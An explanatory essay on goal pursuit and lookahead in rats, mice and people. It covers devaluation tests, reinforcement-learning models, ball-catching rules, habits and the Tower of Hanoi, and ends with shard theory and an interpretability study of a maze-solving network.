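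Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, review the doubts about this experiment. In 1991 the psychologist Ciancia found that later diagrams of the maze were incomplete or wrong, that reports disagreed about the number of trials, and that the method had serious flaws. But Dove and Thompson had already corrected the worst of these flaws in a 1943 replication, which Ciancia didn't mention, and they got the same result.

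Bouchekioua and colleagues accept the result but explain it by association. In their account, the rats learn during training that path 2 leads to the shared stretch, and then learn that the shared stretch leads to a block. They link the two, so path 2 becomes a sign of the block and they avoid it. The same effect appears in experiments where an animal first learns that a light precedes a tone, then that the tone precedes a shock, and comes to fear the light.

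The association explains why rats avoid path 2 without assuming sudden insight, but it still requires them to follow a chain of links to an outcome they have never reached by that path. If a rat does this for each path and then chooses, it is looking ahead, even if every link is a simple association. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) simulated a network of neurons that can solve Tolman and Honzik's maze this way. The network uses spreading activation, like Mataric's robot Toto, but its signal weakens at each link, so the strongest signal at the junction comes from the shortest open path.

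Tolman's other famous maze is much weaker evidence. In the 1946 sunburst maze, rats learned a winding route to food, then found it blocked and could choose from a fan of new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 experiments with this maze, including the original. Animals took shortcuts more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, and in 32% they preferred paths next to the one they had learned.

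Rats can take new paths under some conditions. Singer and colleagues trained rats to find food in two arms of a three-armed maze, then opened new passages from the middle arm to both side arms. When the arms looked alike in training, the rats chose the passage to the side arm with food 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the arms had different linings, 15 of 20 rats chose the correct passage on the first test.

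An animal can also take a shortcut without lookahead. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice trained to find food at one site and then at another could travel directly between the two. Desert ants can do the same by computing *g* − *x* with a new *g*.

### Food that has gone bad

Tolman also tried something close to a devaluation test, and his rats failed it. Bouchekioua and colleagues describe the experiment, which he published in 1932. Rats learned to go through a white curtain to reach a box of food. Tolman then put them directly into the box and gave them an electric shock. Back at the start, they ran through the curtain as before. They began to hesitate only after they had run to the box themselves and received a shock, and by the third trial they refused to go.

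In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson got the opposite result with a better-controlled experiment. Rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food pellet and got a second type free, whether or not they pressed. The researchers then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, no food came, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing produced. Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

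With more training, this sensitivity can disappear. In a study Adams published the next year, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. By Dickinson's criterion, the lever press had turned from a goal-directed action into a habit.

Overtraining doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn to press two levers for two different foods can remain sensitive to devaluation for much longer. Habits form sooner when food depends on elapsed time than when it depends on the number of presses, perhaps because the time-based schedule gives the rat less evidence that pressing more brings more food.

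### Learning with and without a model

Researchers often explain these results with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compares three types of learner.

Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left, go through a door and eat cheese worth 10 to it, or turn right and eat grain worth 6.

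- A model-free learner stores only a value for each turn, 10 for left and 6 for right. After each trip, it corrects the value of the turn it took with a rule like *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*), the one that also fitted the ants' growing caution.
- A model-based learner stores where each turn leads and what is there. At the junction, it follows the links from both turns and compares the outcomes, which is lookahead.
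- A learner with a successor representation stores how much time it can expect to spend at each later place after each turn. It stores the worth of the places separately and multiplies the two.

Now suppose that, away from the junction, either the rat eats the cheese in its home cage and gets ill, so the cheese is worth 0, or an experimenter puts the rat down at the door and it finds the way to the cheese blocked. The table shows which way each learner turns the next time it is at the junction.

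| Learner | Cheese made the rat ill | Door is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | Right | Left |
| Model-based | Right | Right |

The model-free learner has to turn left and reach the bad cheese to learn that turning left is now worth less. With *a* = 0.2, its value for turning left falls from 10 to 8, 6.4 and then 5.12, so it turns right only after three bad trips. The successor representation adapts to the bad cheese at once because it stores the cheese's value separately. But it still predicts that turning left leads to the cheese, and it needs new trips from the junction to correct this prediction.

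The successor representation is another way to pass the devaluation test without lookahead. Tolman and Honzik's maze is more like the blocked door, because the rats learned about the block without taking path 2. If their result is sound, it is stronger evidence for lookahead than the better-known devaluation result.

De Cothi and colleagues tested which learning algorithm best described the behavior of nine rats on a square platform of 100 removable sections. The rats first learned to reach a hidden goal on the complete platform. The researchers then removed sections to block the way, creating 25 layouts. The rats had ten trials on each layout, with 45 seconds per trial. They sometimes took a nearly optimal path on the first trial of a new layout, but they generally reached the goal more often as they gained experience of that layout.

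The successor representation fitted the rats' behaviour best in 60% of trials, and the model-free learner fitted worst overall. When a route required moving away from the goal, simulated model-free learners tended to stay in the same area and fail. The rats adapted faster than the model-free learners but reached the goal less often than the model-based ones.

### How the brain might choose between habit and plan

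If rats have both a model-free and a model-based system, something has to determine which one controls behaviour. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential answer in 2005. In their theory, each system estimates the value of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control.

The model-based system learns faster because it can use each experience to evaluate many actions. But following a chain of links involves errors and shortcuts in the calculation, which practice doesn't remove. The model-free system starts out very uncertain and improves with every reward. Suppose that after *n* rewards the uncertainties are

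model-based: 1 + 50/*n*

model-free: 250/*n*

These formulas are only an illustration, with numbers chosen to fit Adams's result. After 100 rewards, the uncertainty is 1.5 for planning and 2.5 for habit, so the rat plans and stops pressing for bad food. After 500, it is 1.1 for planning and 0.5 for habit, so the rat acts from habit. The two uncertainties are equal at 200 rewards.

The theory also explains why rats with two levers and two foods stay flexible for longer, since the model-free system has more to learn. Studies of brain damage support the idea of separate systems. In 2004, Henry Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, remained sensitive to devaluation after training that made other rats' lever pressing habitual.

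Shamash and colleagues' mice also seem to need two systems. After the wall was removed, mice that had learned to run to its edge kept running to where the edge had been. Mice that had no shelter while the wall was up hadn't learned a route, and later ran straight to the shelter. A simulated mouse could reproduce both behaviours by using its stored values when at least one was high enough and a fast planner otherwise. Shamash and colleagues think that choosing between the systems based on uncertainty would also work. They add that the second system need not be a planner, because an instinct to run directly towards a recently visited shelter would give the same result.

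The basic distinction has lasted, but few researchers now expect two cleanly separate systems to explain everything. The successor representation lies between them, and the mouse's subgoals combine a map with stored values. Some theorists doubt that habits store values and think repetition alone strengthens them. It is still unclear how the brain would measure the uncertainty that Daw and colleagues' theory depends on.

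### Spiders and rodents on the four tests

| Test | *Portia* | Mice | Rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Not tested in these studies | Pass; fled to a remembered shelter from different places | Often reached a hidden goal from new starting points |
| New obstacle | Pass on an unfamiliar apparatus | Not tested at the first meeting | Sometimes took a near-optimal path at once, usually improved over several trials |
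| Dead end | Prompt pass, moving away from the prey | Usually avoided a known dead end | Backed out and tended to take the only open path |
| Changed goal or route | Not tested in these studies | Many kept running to the edge of a missing wall | Pass after moderate training, fail after long training |

### Sequences in the rat's hippocampus

Researchers can also check for lookahead directly in rats by recording from place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each place cell fires most when the rat is at a particular place. By recording many of them at once, researchers can tell which place the cells represent at any moment, and it isn't always where the rat is.

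In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the position represented by their place cells moved ahead of them, down one arm and then the other. This looks much like comparing two routes. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from rats that had to return repeatedly to a food well in an open arena. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in an order that traced a path from its current position to the well, and the rat then tended to take a similar path. This happened even when the rat had not travelled between those two points before.

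Researchers call these rapid sequences replay when they occur while the animal is resting or pausing. They disagree about whether replay guides the next choice. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) tested rats in an eight-armed maze where the location of the food kept changing. The places the rats replayed before a choice did not predict where they went. The rats mostly replayed places where they had found food earlier and places they had not visited for a while, which suggests that replay serves to preserve memories.

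An animal may be planning even when it replays a route it doesn't take, because to compare routes it must also represent the ones it rejects. Chun-Ting Wu and colleagues (2017) found that rats replayed the path into a part of a track where they had received shocks, then turned back before reaching it. But some sequences that represent places ahead of a moving rat may have little to do with choosing. Abraham Vollan and colleagues (2025) found that these sequences alternate between left and right even in open arenas, and can extend into places the rat has never visited.

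In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of brain activity in which replay occurs. Rats then made more errors when they had to choose an arm by remembering which one they had just visited. The interruption affected all replay during those bursts, so the experiment doesn't show that replaying a particular route makes the rat take it. In *Neural circuits for goal-directed navigation across species*, Basu and Nagel describe place cells whose activity points towards a goal and shifts when the goal moves, but say it is unclear how the brain turns such signals into movement.

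Replay could also help a rat plan without guiding its next step. If the rat, while resting, replays the way from path 2 into a blocked stretch, it can lower the stored value of path 2 before it returns to the junction. There it would avoid path 2 at once by following the stored value, having already connected path 2 with the blocked stretch. An experimenter watching the junction could not tell this rat from one that looked ahead after reaching it.

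## Rules of thumb, habits and plans in people

People can describe their plans, and they certainly look ahead at least some of the time, but it is less clear how much of their everyday goal pursuit depends on looking ahead. For example, a fielder trying to catch a ball could work out where it will land and run straight there, but a simple rule would also bring her to the right place.

### The ball-catching rule

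The physicist Seville Chapman published the rule in 1968. Suppose a ball is flying straight towards a fielder, and let *α* be the angle between the ground and her line of sight to the ball. If the ball is at height *h* and its horizontal distance from her is *d*, then, ignoring her own height,

tan *α* = *h*/*d*

The rule is to run so that this tangent grows at a constant rate *c*. After *t* seconds it should be

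tan *α* = *ct*

*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (Zaal, Bongers and colleagues, 2012) explains how a fielder can correct her speed by using the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation. If the tangent grows faster and faster, the ball will pass over her head, so she needs to move back. If its growth slows, the ball will drop in front of her, so she needs to move forward.

Combining the two equations gives *d* = *h*/(*ct*). When the ball lands, *h* is zero, so *d* is also zero and the fielder is at the ball. This holds whatever the shape of the ball's path. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, show that the rule also adjusts the fielder's run for air resistance, which makes real balls land short of where a perfect arc would take them.

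For example, suppose there is no air resistance and a ball stays in the air for 4 seconds, landing 60 metres from the batter. The fielder starts 70 metres from the batter. Just after the hit, she sees the tangent of the ball's elevation angle growing by about 0.28 per second, and she runs so that it keeps growing at that rate.

| Time | Ball's height | Ball's distance from batter | Tangent | Fielder's distance from ball | Fielder's distance from batter |
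|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14.7 m | 15 m | 0.28 | 52.5 m | 67.5 m |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 30 m | 0.56 | 35 m | 65 m |
| 3 s | 14.7 m | 45 m | 0.84 | 17.5 m | 62.5 m |
| 4 s | 0 m | 60 m | 1.12 | 0 m | 60 m |

The fielder runs in at a steady 2.5 metres per second and meets the ball at 60 metres, without ever using that distance. If she had stood still, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle would have been 0.27, 0.49 and 0.59 after one, two and three seconds. She would have seen from this slowing growth that she had to run forward.

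This is feedback, like the signals that keep a torpedo on course. If the ball flies to one side, the fielder can add a second rule and run so that the compass direction to the ball stays the same.

Several experiments fit the rule. Zaal and colleagues describe studies in which catchers adjusted their speed so that the tangent grew at a nearly constant rate. When balls reached the same place by higher or lower paths, people ran there in different ways, which they wouldn't need to do if they knew the landing point from the start.

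A stricter test used virtual balls, some of which flew along physically impossible paths. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had 12 baseball and softball players chase the balls while wearing a headset (Brown University, 2010). On the impossible paths, a mental model of normal flight would predict the wrong landing point. The players' movements matched Chapman's rule better than they matched prediction or a rival rule about the shape of the ball's path across the field of view.

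The rule can also mislead a fielder. A baseball hit almost straight up has strong backspin, which can bend its path into a sharp point or even a loop. In *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008), McBeath, Nathan and colleagues simulated a fielder who followed the rule under such balls. For one ball, the simulated fielder ran back, then forward, then back again. Professional infielders often stagger like this, and former major-league players told the researchers that the model matched their experience. But the researchers didn't measure real runs, and a fielder who instead predicted a normal flight would also go wrong.

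### Do catchers also predict?

The rule works only while the fielder can see the ball. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder, so he can't have followed the rule the whole time.

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) argues that people predict even when they can see the ball. Its model estimates where and when the ball will land from what the fielder sees, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity, and keeps updating the estimate as she runs. In normal gravity, the model and Chapman's rule lead to almost the same run, so the researchers raised or lowered gravity by 10% in a virtual-reality game.

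Eleven people provided usable data. In stronger gravity, people who had to run forward took a path that curved further away from the ball. Chapman's rule, extended to balls that land to one side, predicted less of a curve. The predictive model got the direction of the change right under the assumption that people mostly adapted to the new gravity but still gave some weight to Earth's.

This is good evidence that knowledge of gravity affects how people run. But the balls landed only 3 metres from where the players started, and the researchers hid each ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked players to go where they thought it would land. That may have encouraged them to predict more than an outfielder would.

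A fielder can also run as Chapman's rule prescribes without using it. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a 2016 model by Boris Belousov and colleagues that chooses movements to maximize the chance of a catch, given uncertain vision and slow reactions. The model doesn't measure any of the angles in Chapman's rule or its rivals, but when it had enough time to watch the ball, its runs satisfied all of those rules. When time was short compared with its reaction delay, it relied more on prediction.

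Which method works better depends on the conditions. In Höfer and colleagues' simulations, prediction worked better when there were random errors in what the fielder saw, while Chapman's rule worked better when there was air resistance that the predictor had not allowed for. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* argues that people need both prediction and reaction, because nerve signals are too slow for purely reactive control and a target can change course after a prediction is made.

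Even if Aguado and López-Moliner are right, a fielder who predicts one landing point and runs to it isn't looking ahead any more than the cat chasing the mouse is. Deciding whether to chase the ball is a different problem. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people's judgements of whether they could catch a ball did not depend on Chapman's rule.

### Habits that outlast their reward

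A fielder following a rule keeps responding to the ball, but a habit can continue when its result is no longer worth having. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, describe habits as behaviour that cues in people's surroundings have come to trigger. A cue can be a place, a person or the previous step in a routine, and it triggers the behaviour because the two have often occurred together.

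In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) ran something like a devaluation test in a cinema, giving some people fresh popcorn and others week-old popcorn. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, and how hungry they were made little difference. Lumen Learning's *Healthy Habits* reports that when people watched videos in a meeting room instead, how much they ate depended far more on whether the popcorn was fresh, even if they had a strong cinema habit.

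In a second experiment, the researchers asked some cinema-goers to eat with their non-dominant hand. According to a University of Southern California news release, these people, even those with strong habits, ate much less stale popcorn than fresh. Switching hands disrupted the usual sequence of movements, although the cinema and its cues were the same.

Rats get no food during a devaluation test, whereas the cinema-goers tasted the bad popcorn with every mouthful and kept eating. But Neal and colleagues could not assign popcorn habits at random, so people with strong habits may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about how popcorn tastes.

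To show that repetition itself makes people insensitive to devaluation, researchers have to create the habit. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done this. They trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training they kept pressing.

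In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through longer training. Two repeated Tricomi's experiment, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people would mistakenly make responses that no longer earned anything. More training did not make people less sensitive to the change in value in any of the five, although it had made Adams's rats habitual.

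One explanation is that people form habits in the laboratory but usually override them. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols for four days, then changed the keys for some of the symbols. People pressed the new keys when they had time to think, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. A person in a quiet laboratory who expects a test may have enough time and attention to stop a habit that they would follow in a dark cinema.

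People often stop following an everyday habit once it fails. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who knows that his usual door is closed for renovation but walks to it anyway while thinking about his research. He uses that knowledge only after he reaches the door and notices his mistake, and then he goes to another door.

### If-then plans

People can also deliberately link a cue to an action. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", which he called implementation intentions. For example, someone whose goal is to exercise more could add a cue and a response by planning, "If I get home from work on a Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes."

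In a 1997 experiment, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report about how they spent Christmas Eve and send it within two days. Some also had to decide when and where they would write it. Of these, 71% sent the report on time, compared with 32% of the others.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in a 2006 meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people without one. In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the type of outcome. On the same assumption, the average person with a plan did better than about 61% to 75% of people without a plan. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the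 plan and put it in a clear if-then form.

Despite these averages, plans don't help with everything. In 2018, Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported a field experiment in which gym members planned the days and times of their visits. The plans had no measurable effect on how often they went. Each visit takes effort, and a cue that reminds people to go doesn't make it less tiring.

An if-then plan is a heuristic that a person makes deliberately. She foresees a moment when she is likely to forget or give in, and chooses a response in advance. When the moment comes, she can act without comparing her options again. An observer who saw only the response could easily mistake it for a habit, although she may never have done it before.

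Desert ants also learn rules for avoiding a trap, but only after falling into it, whereas a person can make a rule for a trap she has only imagined.

### Moves that lead away from the goal

In some problems, every solution requires undoing earlier progress. The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. It usually starts with three discs of different sizes stacked on one of three rods. The player has to move the stack to another rod, one disc at a time, without putting any disc on a smaller one.

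Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, treat the three-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle as a maze. The discs have 27 possible arrangements, with 39 links between them, and solving the puzzle means finding a path from one arrangement to another.

Suppose the stack is on rod A and has to go to rod C. The shortest solution has seven moves:

| Move | Disc | From | To | Discs on C afterwards |
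|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | Medium | A | B | 1 |
| 3 | Small | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | Large | A | C | 1 |
| 5 | Small | B | A | 1 |
| 6 | Medium | B | C | 2 |
| 7 | Small | A | C | 3 |

The third move takes the small disc off C, the rod where it has to end up. A player who refused to take any disc off C would get stuck after the second move, able only to move the medium disc back and forth between A and B. Other routes have the same problem, because the large disc can't move to C until the other two are on B, and they can't both get to B unless one of them has been on C. Like the ants' load-carrying puzzle, this is a form of the dead-end test.

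Healthy people find such moves difficult, and people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, find them even harder. In 1995, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman compared 20 patients with such damage with 20 healthy people. The patients solved fewer problems and had particular trouble when they had to move a disc away from its goal. Robin Morris and colleagues found a similar difficulty in 1997 in patients with damage to the left frontal lobe.

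Goel and Grafman didn't think their results showed that the patients couldn't look ahead. Both groups seemed to use the same strategy, and the patients may have failed because they didn't see, or couldn't resolve, the conflict between the next step and the final goal. It is similarly unclear whether Köhler's dog at the fence could look ahead.

Donnarumma and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Their model breaks the puzzle into subgoals, such as clearing a rod. It does well if it picks arrangements from which many short routes lead to other arrangements. If it picks the arrangements that look most like the final one, it has the same difficulty people have with moves that lead away from the goal.

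A player can solve the puzzle without looking ahead by following two rules. On every odd move, the player shifts the smallest disc one step in the order A, C, B, A, and on every even move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. These rules produce the seven moves in the table, including the third, so solving the puzzle doesn't prove lookahead either. To test for planning, researchers have to use players who don't know the rules and starting positions where the rules don't apply.

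Solution times can show more about how people solve such puzzles. In *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009) used a related puzzle with three coloured balls on pegs of different heights. They compared how quickly solution times grew for people and for computer programs that searched for the shortest solution. A program that could remember only the path it was working on had to examine many of the same positions repeatedly.

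| Moves in the shortest solution | Steps with limited memory | Steps with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 32 |
| 5 | 311 | 56 |
| 8 | 10,010 | 90 |

For problems of up to five moves, the times of both older and younger adults roughly tripled with each extra move, much like those of the program with limited memory, as one would expect if people were trying out sequences in their heads. But the younger group's times didn't rise significantly between five and eight moves. If the earlier trend had continued, an eight-move problem would have taken them about 32 times as long as a five-move problem.

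Fimbel and colleagues think people began by exploring systematically and then found more efficient strategies. The younger adults also moved the balls about 25% faster after the test than before it, but that gain was too small to explain the result. The hardest problems always came last, however, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty.

### How practice changes planning

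Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that people planned further ahead with practice at a board game (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023), whereas practice replaced planning with habit in Adams's rats. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple enough to model but has too many possible positions for anyone to memorise.

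One model of how people play a board game scores a position by its patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then searches the most promising moves and replies, drops moves that look much worse and sometimes misses a pattern. Researchers fitted the model to people's moves to estimate how many moves ahead each person looked. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones.

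The researchers couldn't observe planning depth directly, so these estimates depend on the model. But the model also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which makes the estimates more credible. The result is consistent with the research on rats because the tasks differ. A rat that presses the same lever 500 times faces the same choice each time, whereas players rarely see the same position twice, so a stored response is of little use to them.

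Lookahead still depends on heuristics in this model, because a player can't follow every line of play to the end. She has to stop somewhere and judge the position by its patterns. Experts also remembered the patterns on the board more accurately, which could help them look further ahead.

### Sticking to a chosen goal

People who plan well can still be slow to give up a goal. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that merely choosing a goal makes people more likely to stay with it. In one study, people chose between two goals and learned how demanding each would be either before or after choosing. Those who learned this afterwards mostly kept their choice, although they had not put any work into it. The usual explanation, that people hate to waste the effort they have put in, can't account for this.

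In another experiment, people worked step by step towards a chosen goal while they received news about its value and that of the alternatives. They should sometimes have switched, but they paid less and less attention to the alternatives as they went on. They still reacted when their own goal lost value, so they would pass a devaluation test but fail a test in which a better option appeared. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the other options.

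Holton and colleagues suggest three reasons why this stubbornness might be useful. It saves the effort of repeatedly comparing all possible goals. It protects a long-term goal from passing temptations, such as buying a takeaway on the way home to cook. It can also make progress rewarding when the real benefit is remote, as when people play football for their health but care mainly about scoring. These arguments are reasonable, but the laboratory tasks mostly measured the disadvantages of commitment rather than its benefits in daily life.

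A simple rule could produce this pattern. Under it, a person keeps to her goal as long as it is going better than some stored standard, such as her usual rate of progress, and considers alternatives only when it is going worse. Animals seem to use a similar rule to decide when to leave a patch of food.

| Test | People's result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Pass | Fielders can reach a ball from different starting points, whether or not they predict where it will land |
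| New obstacle | Pass, sometimes after a habit has failed | The professor in Wood and colleagues' example goes to another door |
| Dead end | Pass, with difficulty | Healthy people can solve the Tower of Hanoi; patients with prefrontal damage often can't |
| Changed goal or route | Mixed | Habitual eaters finished as much stale popcorn as fresh, but longer training didn't create such habits in the laboratory |

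People are often more flexible about the route than about the goal. Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook who finds the shop out of lasagne sheets and drives to another without considering a different recipe. They also describe an experiment in which people tended to choose a goal by how rewarding it had been before, as a model-free learner would, and then planned how to reach it. Someone who clings to a poor goal may therefore be planning carefully, but only about how to reach it. In an if-then plan, by contrast, the planning comes first and the automatic response later.

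## Shard theory of human values

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that past reward shapes nearly all human values, not only which goals people choose in an experiment. They call this shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reward has shaped and certain contexts activate. Examples include a fondness for doughnuts and caring about a friend.

Pope and Turner work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals fit human values. They study how people form values because they know of no other process that reliably produces minds that care about one another.

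### From a sip of juice to a plan

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The detailed wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next. And innate reward circuits strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to a reward. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

1. A hungry baby happens to sip some juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity led to the sip. After a few repetitions she has a simple rule: if a juice pouch is in the middle of her view, reach for it.
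2. Meanwhile, by learning to predict, her brain builds a world model, which can represent a pouch that is behind her.
3. One day she turns round, sees the pouch and grabs it by the old rule. The reward now also strengthens turning round when her model places juice behind her.
4. Her model can also predict what her movements will lead to, so she learns to plan in a crude way. Reward strengthens any influence that favours plans ending in juice. These influences and the older rules together make up her juice shard.
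5. Other rewards build other shards, such as one for being near friendly adults. When several are active, they compete to steer the same plan.

Pope and Turner describe this competition as bidding. A shard "bids" for a plan if its activity makes the brain more likely to carry it out. The theory doesn't specify how large the bids are or how the brain combines them.

Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate brain regions for fleeing, mating and tracking prey send signals to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. Unlike these regions, which compete over actions, a mature shard can influence a plan with many steps.

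The baby's first rule is a heuristic, but the mature juice shard works through lookahead, using a world model and a planner that it shares with the other shards. Readers often miss this and take the theory to mean that people are bundles of reflexes. Pope and Turner compare most shards to a thermostat, and they don't think of shards as little people with plans of their own.

"The shard theory of human values" also argues that the shard forms around juice rather than around reward. The brain activity that led to the first sips involved juice pouches but no thoughts about reward circuits, so the reward strengthened an influence towards juice. If an adult with this shard considers having a wire put into her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit, her world model predicts that she will drink less juice afterwards, so the shard influences her against having the wire.

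### Persistence, inconsistency and self-binding

A mature shard would produce goal pursuit in the full sense. If someone moves the juice to a cupboard, the child's world model changes, and the shard makes her more likely to choose plans that involve opening the cupboard. She can also return to the goal after an interruption, because thinking of juice is enough to activate the shard.

The same mechanism would make people inconsistent. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to people's rewards for helping children having come mostly from face-to-face encounters, so that seeing a child activates the shard more strongly than reading about one.

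A shard that can steer planning can also keep a rival from becoming active. Suppose a shopper has a shard for sweets and one for health, with these strengths (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Where she is | Sweets shard | Health shard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shop entrance | 1 | 2 | She prefers not to buy sweets |
| In front of the sweets | 3 | 2 | She buys sweets |

At the entrance, her world model predicts what will happen in front of the sweets. The health shard is still the stronger one at this point, and it favours a route that avoids that aisle. A person with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to take the detour, since walking past the sweets wouldn't change her decision.

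The psychiatrist George Ainslie had explained such behaviour decades earlier as bargaining between a person's successive selves. In his account, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is now worth

*A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, a drink this evening is worth 5, and a clear head tomorrow is worth 9. This evening the drink wins, by 5 to 4.5. Five days earlier the clear head would have won, by 1.29 to 0.83, so the person planned not to drink and then changed her mind.

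Her present self can't force her later selves to abstain, but it can treat tonight as a precedent. If drinking tonight means also drinking on the same evening in each of the next two weeks, the three drinks are worth 5 + 5/8 + 5/15, or about 5.96. The three clear heads are worth 9/2 + 9/9 + 9/16, or about 6.06, so she abstains. On this view, a personal rule such as "never on a weekday" works because each self has a reason to keep the bargain as long as it expects the others to.

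Ainslie's parties are one person at different times, brought into conflict by delay, whereas shards are all present at once and the context determines which are strong. If someone hides the sweets without changing how soon the shopper could eat them, shard theory therefore predicts that she will find them easier to resist, while Ainslie's formula alone predicts no change. Pope and Turner suspect that the discount curve is a by-product of shards, but they admit that they cannot satisfactorily explain why immediate and delayed rewards should activate different shards.

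The overview *Shard Theory* comes closer to Ainslie's view, suggesting that some shards are sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other and that this might explain weakness of will. A shard that can negotiate would have to be much more capable than the comparison with a thermostat implies.

### The network that went for the cheese or the corner

Turner and others soon looked for shards in an artificial neural network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each move. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to that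 corner earned about the same reward.

The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere. They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

The mouse's choice depended on context. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the paths divided. Three such distances were enough to predict the choice in 82% of mazes. One was the straight-line distance from the dividing point to the cheese, which does not affect how soon the mouse can get there. But leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, so its separate effect is uncertain.

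Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The team then replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

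These channels work much like the FC2 neurons that hold a fly's goal heading, and the researchers could steer the mouse by editing them. When they raised a single number out of 32,768, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that number corresponded to. They couldn't send it everywhere, and places far from the path to the corner were the hardest. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

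The team could also change the two pulls separately. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. In most mazes, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened the pull towards it, and the two changes worked together. But adding the cheese difference didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't weaken the pull of the corner.

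One control gave weaker results. Across every square in 30 mazes, replacing the values in the 11 channels changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions differed and 0.88% when they matched. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero.

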